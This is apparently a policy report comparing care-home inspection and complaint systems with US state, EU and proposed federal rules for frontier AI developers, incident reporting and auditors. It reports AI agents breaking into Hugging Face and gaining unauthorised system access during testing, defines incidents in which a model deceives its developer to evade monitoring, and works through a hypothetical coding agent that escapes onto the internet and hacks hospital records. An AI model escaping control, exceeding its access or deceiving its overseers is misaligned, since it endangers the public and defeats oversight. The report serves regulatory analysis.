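In the United States, the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) relies on state agencies to investigate complaints about nursing homes. The agencies must start an on-site investigation within two days if a complaint suggests "immediate jeopardy", the most serious category, and within ten days if the complaint is high priority. The American record is easier to measure than the English one because fixed deadlines let people count how often agencies miss them.

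The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has found late complaint investigations several times. Its report *A Few States Fell Short in Timely Investigation* covers 2011 to 2015, when the annual number of complaints rose by a third. States carried out nearly all the required on-site investigations, and almost every state did most of them on time. But almost a quarter of states missed the federal threshold for investigating high-priority complaints on time in all five years. HHS OIG notes that earlier reports by it and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had also found late investigations.

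Two states accounted for most of the late immediate-jeopardy investigations, and four for almost half of the late high-priority ones, according to HHS OIG's *Nursing Home Complaints*. This concentration looks more like a failure to deal with particular agencies than a flaw in the rule.

Skilled Nursing News' *OIG* (2019) gives figures for 2017 and 2018 from HHS OIG's follow-up study, *States Continued To Fall Short in Meeting Required Timeframes*. States were late in investigating 964 of 5,451 immediate-jeopardy complaints in 2017 (about 18%) and 670 of 5,245 in 2018 (about 13%). Over the same period, late high-priority investigations rose from 5,305 to 6,540. States may have moved staff to the most urgent cases at the expense of the next tier, though the figures alone don't establish this.

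The study recommended that CMS train all states on its updated guidance for sorting complaints and find new ways to deal with states that persistently miss deadlines. HHS OIG still listed both recommendations as open in April 2026.

CMS has put some pressure on states in the meantime. It required them to cut delays in immediate-jeopardy investigations by 25% in fiscal year 2023, and 14 of the 17 states it scored did so, according to the trade publication McKnight's. It also told states to halve their overdue routine inspections, and 20 of the 34 states with enough of a backlog to be scored succeeded. CMS noted that serious complaints had kept rising while the budget stayed flat. A complaint channel that receives more complaints each year needs more investigators each year to meet its deadlines.

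### Abuse in youth treatment facilities

In June 2024 the US Senate Finance Committee published *Warehouses of Neglect*, a staff report on residential treatment facilities for young people. It followed a two-year investigation of four large operators: Universal Health Services, Acadia Healthcare, Devereux Advanced Behavioral Health and Vivant Behavioral Healthcare. According to Disability Scoop's *Residential Facilities Put Kids With IDD At Risk, Senate Investigators Say* (2024), investigators found that children regularly suffered physical, sexual and verbal abuse, and that the misuse of restraint and seclusion was rampant. They also found unsanitary conditions and unqualified staff.

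These facilities receive billions of dollars in federal funds, including from Medicaid and child welfare programmes, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Investigation Exposes Systemic Taxpayer-Funded Child Abuse and Neglect*. Medicaid requires psychiatric facilities of this kind to be accredited, so some of those in the investigation probably were. If so, accreditation did not prevent the abuse.

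The committee investigated four companies and did not compare accredited facilities with others, so accredited ones could still be safer on average. The industry's trade association, NABH (2024), complained that the report dwelt on problems and ignored the often life-saving care its members provide. Many facilities may provide such care, but that does not rebut the specific allegations. In October the committee's chair, Ron Wyden, sent the Attorney General what his letter describes as evidence of abuse, neglect and fraud at the four companies (Senate Finance Committee, 2024).

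### What outside checks have caught

The same records also show some successes. States substantiated almost a third of the most serious nursing home complaints each year from 2011 to 2015, according to HHS OIG. The true share of well-founded complaints could be higher, because an investigator who arrives late may find that injuries have healed or witnesses have left.

Even at Winterbourne View, people told outsiders things that managers did not want to hear. In March 2010 a patient told a visiting advocate that a member of staff had squeezed his neck while restraining him. The hospital investigated, started disciplinary action and notified CQC and the police. But Flynn found that the hospital controlled patients' access to advocates.

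Inspectors also found more problems once the BBC's film had prompted them to look harder. CQC reviewed the 23 services that Castlebeck owned in England, and two more of them closed as a result. It also inspected 150 hospitals and care homes for people with learning disabilities. The closures suggest that its inspectors could recognise a bad service when they looked closely.

Dash also credits CQC with uncovering poor maternity care at Furness General Hospital in Morecambe Bay, where inspections found weak leadership, too few staff and bad clinical practice. The findings led to changes in policy and safety procedures. But the deaths that prompted the wider investigation took place between 2004 and 2013, so CQC hardly caught the problems early. Richards argues, in a review on CQC's website, that effective regulation can identify failings and help providers improve. The review cites case studies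 that CQC published about itself, which are likely to favour the successes.

In a CQC survey, 76% of respondents considered the inspection report and rating when choosing a care home, and one in ten changed their choice after checking the report. Ratings therefore give homes a commercial reason to do well, provided the ratings are recent enough to be accurate.

### Whether inspection improves care

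A regulator can catch bad homes without making care better in general. In 2018 Alliance Manchester Business School and the King's Fund, a health think tank, published an evaluation of CQC's effect on providers, which Dash summarises. The evaluators described eight ways in which regulation might work. For example, a provider might improve because it expects a visit, follow an inspector's orders, or respond to what patients and buyers learn from a report.

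The evaluators did find effects in their interviews and other qualitative evidence. Providers said that dealing with CQC made them reflect on their work and improved teamwork and leadership. Significant effects of the inspections and ratings themselves were hard to identify. A follow-up, which CQC commissioned and published in 2020, concluded that the regulator could be an important driver of change but was not consistently one.

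One explanation is that inspection doesn't do much. Another is that it works through deterrence, which this kind of research could easily miss. If a home hires an extra night nurse because an inspector might turn up, its care improves before the visit, so a comparison of the months before and after shows no change. To measure the full effect, researchers would need similar homes that expect no inspection, but in England it is a crime to run a care home outside the system.

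The comparison is also biased because regulators visit the worst homes most often, and some of those would have improved anyway once a bad manager left or a staffing crisis passed. This makes inspection look more effective than it is. Closer inspection also uncovers more faults, so a home's record may get worse while its care improves.

These problems make a null result weak evidence against inspection, but they do not show that inspection is a strong deterrent. Staff at Winterbourne View abused patients even though it was a registered hospital that officials visited. Inspections and complaint channels do little to deter staff who do not expect visitors to see the abuse or complaints to lead to action.

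### Features with evidence behind them

The best-supported feature is making someone clearly responsible for each warning and requiring them to reply to the person who sent it. At Winterbourne View, both the council and CQC acknowledged that they had left the matter to someone else. Phoning Bryan, who had sent the warning, would have taken almost no effort, and he could have told the inspector where to look.

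Pooling reports about the same provider has nearly as much support. The council, the police, the emergency department and the NHS buyers each held part of the record. They might have done nothing with the full record either, but they would have found it much harder to treat each incident as a one-off.

The backlogs in both countries also show that a legal right to complain, or a power to inspect, achieves little without enough staff to handle the complaints and carry out the inspections. Deadlines with published results help, since they allowed the inspector general to identify the states responsible for most of the delay. The improvement after CMS set targets is encouraging, but the evidence is a simple before-and-after comparison, and some of the backlog was left over from the pandemic.

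The case for specialist inspectors rests on consistent testimony from providers and CQC's own staff, and on CQC's two decisions that it needed them. This is decent evidence that generalist inspectors lose the confidence of the people they inspect, but weaker evidence that specialists prevent more harm.

Unannounced visits plausibly help because they give a home less time to hide things. But the reporter who exposed Winterbourne View spent five weeks there posing as a member of staff, and a surprise visit lasting a day might have found much less. It is also plausible but unproven that private accreditation adds protection where the state already inspects, or that the threat of closure keeps most homes in line.

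## Registering AI developers and reporting incidents to the state

Under frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, developers publish some documents, send others to a state office and report certain accidents, but they do not need approval to train or release a model. The European Union (EU) does not license developers either, although it can restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. By contrast, a care home in England cannot open until its regulator is satisfied that it meets the legal requirements.

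### What developers must file in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied much of it. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer has four main duties:

1. Publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must explain how the developer decides which capabilities could be catastrophic, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using models internally.
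2. Publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new model, with summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default is every three months, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing.
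4. Report any critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

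SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer. It sets no maximum level of risk and no point at which training must stop. But a developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to file a document, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The penalty for breaking a framework gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the promises in it vague. New York requires slightly more, since its frameworks must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

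SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents too, and to publish a shorter transparency report. However, its civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that conceals an incident faces no civil penalty under it. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same gap.

New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main addition to the California model is registration. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement giving its names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. For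 a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%, so its list will usually be empty. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model's ownership changes. It must also pay a share of the cost of running the scheme.

The filings go to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within New York's Department of Financial Services. The state has already launched its registration portal, and companies must register by 1 January, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A developer that operates a frontier model in the state without registering faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company required to register.

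DIGIT appointed its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September and expected more staff within months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review safety frameworks and will evaluate AI systems independently. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. These preparations are sensible, given how badly staff shortages have slowed care regulators, but nobody yet knows how many filings DIGIT will receive or how closely it will read them.

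The Illinois act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers must have a disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. As in the other two states, they must also send regular summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the agency (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). Besides adding the annual audit, the act stops cities and counties from regulating AI (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

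### What counts as an incident

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same words. It is one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
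- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

The first three require actual harm, and mostly physical harm. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that none of the incidents leading AI companies have disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The break-in at Hugging Face would therefore have been reportable, if at all, only as deception. Lawyers could argue at length about whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI or only attacking someone else, and how much the episode raised the risk of catastrophe.

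The state AI laws set a much higher threshold for reporting than residential care does. Australian care providers must report unreasonable force or neglect even if nobody dies, which lets the regulator notice a pattern before a disaster. Under the state AI laws, a developer could have dozens of near misses in a year without having to report any.

The public will learn even less, because California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. Both states will publish annual reports with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents they have reviewed, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Because the laws cover so few companies, the states may have to leave out a lot to keep the reports anonymous.

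### The European Union's rules

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. It can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The Commission publishes a list of the models that it classes as posing systemic risk.

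Developers of listed models must evaluate the models, protect them from theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show compliance, adds deadlines ranging from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

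These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model, with access to the source code if needed. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
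| Registration | None | Disclosure statement by 1 January 2027, renewed at least every two years | Disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 | Notification within two weeks of reaching the threshold |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
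| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for not registering | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
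| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; DIGIT for registration | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Power to stop a model | None in the act | None in the act | None in the published summaries | Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall |

### Whether an authority can stop a model

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send. It can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but SB 53 gives it no power to order developers to do anything.

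New York's registration is not a licence either, because DIGIT cannot turn away a developer that answers every question honestly and pays its share. DIGIT does decide what the disclosure statement must contain, so it could presumably treat an incomplete one as missing. It can also write rules that demand further reports, and the governor is considering requiring emergency switches that would isolate or shut down a model that is out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

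The European Commission has more power. Once a model is on the market, the Commission can evaluate it and, if it finds serious and substantiated concerns about systemic risk, require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. It cannot refuse a developer permission in advance, since the developer only has to notify it.

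### One incident under four laws

Suppose that in 2027 a large developer, with offices in San Francisco and New York, sells a model in the United States and Europe. Its engineers also use the model as a coding agent. On Monday 1 March they discover that the agent has reached the open internet and broken into a company that stores hospital records. Doctors can no longer open the records. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, a hospital in Lyon tells the developer that a patient has died because staff could not check his allergies.

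On Monday, the developer probably doesn't have to report anything to the states. It has lost control of a model, but as far as it knows nobody has been hurt. The answer changes if the agent hid its activity from the company's monitoring in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Wednesday's call settles the matter, because the loss of control has now caused a death. The deadlines are then:

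- **Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m.** If other patients are still in imminent danger, the developer must have told a suitable police or public safety authority. All three states require this.
- **Saturday 6 March, 9 a.m.** The developer must have reported to DIGIT in New York, and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois.
- **Saturday 6 March, end of the day.** If the developer has signed the EU's code of practice, it must have reported the cyberattack to the AI Office, because the code allows five days from learning that its model was involved. The limit is two days if the attack has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The Act itself requires a report without undue delay, whether or not the developer has signed.
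- **Saturday 13 March.** A developer that has signed the code must also have reported the death, for which the code allows ten days.
- **Thursday 18 March.** The developer must have reported to California's Office of Emergency Services.

The state where the developer has its headquarters may be the last to learn of the death. The California and New York acts require the report to include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Neither act obliges the developer to let officials see the agent's logs. A developer that reports on time, tells the truth and has followed its own framework owes no penalty under either act for the death itself, though the family could still sue under ordinary law. The European Commission could demand documents, test the model and make the developer withdraw it from the European market.

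If the patient had survived and the attack had cost hospitals $200 million, it would probably not qualify as a critical safety incident under the state laws, unless the agent had deceived its developer. It would still qualify under the EU rules, because serious harm to property is enough.

### Enforcement so far

The largest enforcement case so far relies on much older law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he alleges public nuisance and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

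The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight and misled the public about its safety work. It also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The state cites about 80 losses of control, which OpenAI itself reported to Bonta's office. International Business Times UK cautions that not all of them are confirmed cyberattacks.

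Bonta called the break-in the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). He also alleged that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better-isolated test environments (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

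The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation, so it would have to prove 400 violations to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. More importantly, it wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, neither of which SB 53 provides for. Bonta's office also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, which let the state demand information well beyond a developer's routine filings.

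The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters in September 2026. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, but an inquiry is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

### The case for licensing developers

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that capabilities spread quickly to other people. A fine imposed afterwards may therefore come too late. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce the standards, which could include a licence to deploy a model widely and perhaps also one to develop it. Aviation,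 drug manufacturing and banking already require licences. But they thought that licensing made sense only for the riskiest activities, and that it could be too burdensome for the models of 2023.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing in 2026, so a licence required only before release would not have prevented the break-in. A licence to train or test frontier models could have required a properly isolated environment first.

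One objection to licensing is that it would be expensive and slow. A licensing authority needs specialists who could earn far more at the companies they assess, and developers would have to wait for decisions. England's care regulator built up a backlog of applications even though it deals with a much more familiar kind of business. A wait of months could be very expensive for an AI developer that releases several models a year, and it could hold back a safer model while an older one stayed in use.

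Licences can also keep out competitors. A new company may not be able to afford the compliance department that a trillion-dollar company can, and established firms can lobby for rules that suit them. A high revenue threshold reduces this problem by exempting most newcomers, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

Weak standards are harder to fix. To refuse a licence fairly, an authority needs to know what a safe model looks like, and current evaluations cannot establish that a model will behave well outside the test. A licence might then give the public false confidence, as registration did at Winterbourne View. But an authority can require secure test environments, working monitoring and a plan for shutting the model down without certifying that the model is safe. It can check those conditions now, and they address the failures that developers have disclosed.

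### The contest in Congress

The leading federal proposal would license auditors instead of developers. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Republican Scott Franklin, Democrat Lori Trahan and other cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Frontier developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. The government would license these organisations and could revoke their licences if their work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach.

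The bill would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have tools it can use before a catastrophe is imminent.

Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The broader package that Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June would block state laws on how companies build AI models for three years. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a combined package in December.

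Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico obtained. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers, who could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the government could then stop a model only under these conditions:

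1. The model poses a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people.
2. The danger comes from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the model evading its developer's control.
3. The Commerce Department asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and the judge agrees.

No other federal agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports, which make up most of the state laws described above.

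Several people who follow AI policy objected to Anthropic's draft bill. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused Anthropic of putting its business interests and political risk ahead of safety. Charlie Bullock, quoted in the same post, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write detailed rules. He said it would give auditors better access to information. Anthropic confirmed it was circulating the draft, and a spokesperson described the policies as "sensible" and in line with the framework the company published in June.

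Bullock also defended the weaker shutdown power on the grounds that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a stronger one. Anthropic said that US export controls, a similar kind of power, had forced it to halt access to two of its models from 12 June until 1 July. Court approval protects a company from an arbitrary order, but it takes time, and the draft already requires the government to wait until the danger is imminent. Letting a judge approve narrower orders earlier, such as a pause in one kind of testing, would offer much of the same protection with less delay.

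Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a third proposal on catastrophic risks. California and New York have already prepared for a federal law. Each state can designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to its own, so that a developer complying with the federal rule also satisfies the state's. New York would still require a copy of every report.

The Trump administration has mainly tried to restrain state regulation of AI. A November 2025 draft executive order, published in Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption*, called SB 53 "complex and burdensome" and planned a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The December order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected,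 and the effort had stalled by June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The accord that President Trump signed with AI companies in September is voluntary and gives no authority the power to enforce it.

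## Who may audit an AI developer, and who pays

In the United States an accountant needs a licence to audit a listed company's books, but anyone can offer to audit an AI developer. On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that will begin to change this. One creates an official mark of expertise that auditors can apply for, and the other a register that some will have to join.

### California's mark of expertise

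Senate Bill 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO). A designated auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing how to measure them. The scheme is voluntary, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria, so there may be no IVOs before then.

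Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether each applicant has enough technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may take a fee at market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result.

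The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. They have to take account of:

- failures to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in an application, audit report or required disclosure
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate records
- lapses in cybersecurity
- other conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence.

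Cybersecurity matters more in AI audits than in most other kinds, because holding a developer's secrets makes an auditor a target for theft. Each independent verification organization (IVO) must report every year on its methods and on any changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence.

The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describe an earlier draft of the bill under which private bodies would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason both to get certified and to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but does not decide the outcome.

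A later draft would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law replaces the commission with working groups, which the agency must convene. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will help write the criteria for its own auditors.

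### California's register of auditors

The second law, Assembly Bill 1405, requires the same agency to open a register of auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows its published safety framework should count as a covered audit, because California law requires large developers to follow theirs. A nonprofit that tests whether a model can help design a virus probably does not need to register, because it tests the model, not the company's legal compliance.

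To register, an auditor must supply its contact details, any accreditations, the California laws it audits under and a description of its services. It must also submit its standard procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about its methods' accuracy. The act requires no exam or minimum experience to register, and the agency must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement.

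The act does set rules for how registered auditors behave:

- An auditor may not take on a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as one.
- It may not audit anything that it designed, developed or operated for the company.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while working on its audit.
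- Someone who worked for the company in the past 12 months may not join the audit if they had material responsibility for its subject.
- The audit team must have the necessary expertise between them.

An earlier version of the rule barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final act lets them start negotiating for a job there the day after they finish. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer therefore still has a reason to audit it leniently.

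The earlier version also expressly prohibited auditors from disclosing confidential information, with some exceptions. The final act has no such rule, although the agency can adopt further professional standards. Developers will probably write confidentiality into their contracts with auditors. These contracts could restrict auditors more than the deleted rule would have, because a developer with bargaining power can leave out the exceptions.

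Licensed accountants can instead follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting. This gives accounting firms an advantage in competing for this work, even though few accountants know how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

Any individual will be able to use the agency's website to report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency may investigate but does not have to, and the act does not entitle the person to a reply. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register after giving the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. For accountants, the California Board of Accountancy investigates and reports back. An auditor may not stop its employees from reporting it or retaliate against those who do.

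The agency estimated that running an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small nonprofit might not be able to.

### What neither law compels

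Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires AI developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 states this expressly, and AB 1405 regulates people who sell audits, not the companies that might buy them. Earlier versions of several California bills would have required independent audits. One draft of the 2025 law on frontier developers, for example, would have required an annual audit, with the results sent to the attorney general. The Assembly committee found that the state had not enacted any such requirement as of July 2026.

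Industry groups opposed AB 1405 partly because the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards, resources and rules of conduct. The committee inferred that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may carry them out. California has now started to build such a framework, which will make the objection harder to raise against the next bill. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CIO Dive that she considers the laws a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI endorsed both laws but would prefer a federal requirement.

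Illinois has taken the opposite order, mandating audits first. Its compulsory audits begin in 2028, when California's criteria will be new and California's register may still be a year away. According to the Assembly committee, the Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, that phrase refers to a detailed body of rules. Frontier AI has no equivalent yet, so the first auditors in Illinois will largely have to choose their own standards.

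The draft federal bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June would require large developers to hire a licensed IVO to audit them twice a year, and to give it prompt access to unredacted documents, staff and records. A federal centre would set the qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs.

### The accreditation chain

People can trust an auditor they know nothing about if somebody reliable has checked the auditor. This requires a standard that defines good practice, an accreditor that decides who is competent to apply it, an auditor that applies it and a company that submits to the audit. A weakness in one of these undermines the ones after it. If the standard is vague, for example, even an excellent auditor can only confirm that the company met a vague standard.

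Accredited auditors already certify how companies manage AI, using standards published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and risk assessments for AI. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO/IEC 17011 sets requirements for accreditors. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an auditor accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001.

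This is a useful check on whether a company makes decisions in an orderly way. But the standard does not limit how dangerous a model may be or specify which tests it must pass, so a company with a well-run process could be certified and still release a dangerous model. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, might suit organisations that evaluate models, but it depends on validated test methods, and most tests for dangerous AI behaviour have not yet been validated.

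| Link | Accounts of US listed companies | AI management systems | Frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accounting and auditing rules | ISO/IEC 42001 | Developers' own safety frameworks; voluntary standards for evaluators |
| Accreditor | State boards and a national oversight board | National accreditation bodies | None yet; California's criteria are due by 2028 |
| Auditor | Licensed accounting firms | Accredited certification companies | A few nonprofits and companies |
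| Audited company | Must have an audit | Can choose to have one | Can choose to have one; Illinois requires it from 2028 |

Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard with questions about test conditions and the evaluator's conflicts of interest, NPR reported. Miles Brundage launched a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), in January 2026. It is working on auditing standards, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years, so he knows what a developer could show an auditor.

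Brundage and his co-authors want another layer of oversight, an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board registers audit firms, writes auditing standards and inspects samples of finished audits. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years, and it can fine them or bar them from these audits. Most of its money comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers, so it does not depend financially on the accountants it inspects.

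An equivalent for AI audits could read an auditor's files and check whether the evidence supported the conclusions. California's register will help, since auditors on it must keep their supporting documents for at least ten years. Inspectors would be hard to find because they would need the same rare skills as the auditors, and with only a handful of auditors to inspect, many inspectors would be former colleagues of the people they were inspecting. The abuse in accredited American youth treatment facilities also suggests that accreditation is worth little without follow-up.

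### When the company chooses and pays

Even a well-qualified auditor has a reason to please the company that hires it. A developer that dislikes an auditor's report can hire a different one next year, and other developers may hear that the auditor is difficult. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry as "Is my business going to dry up?" in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

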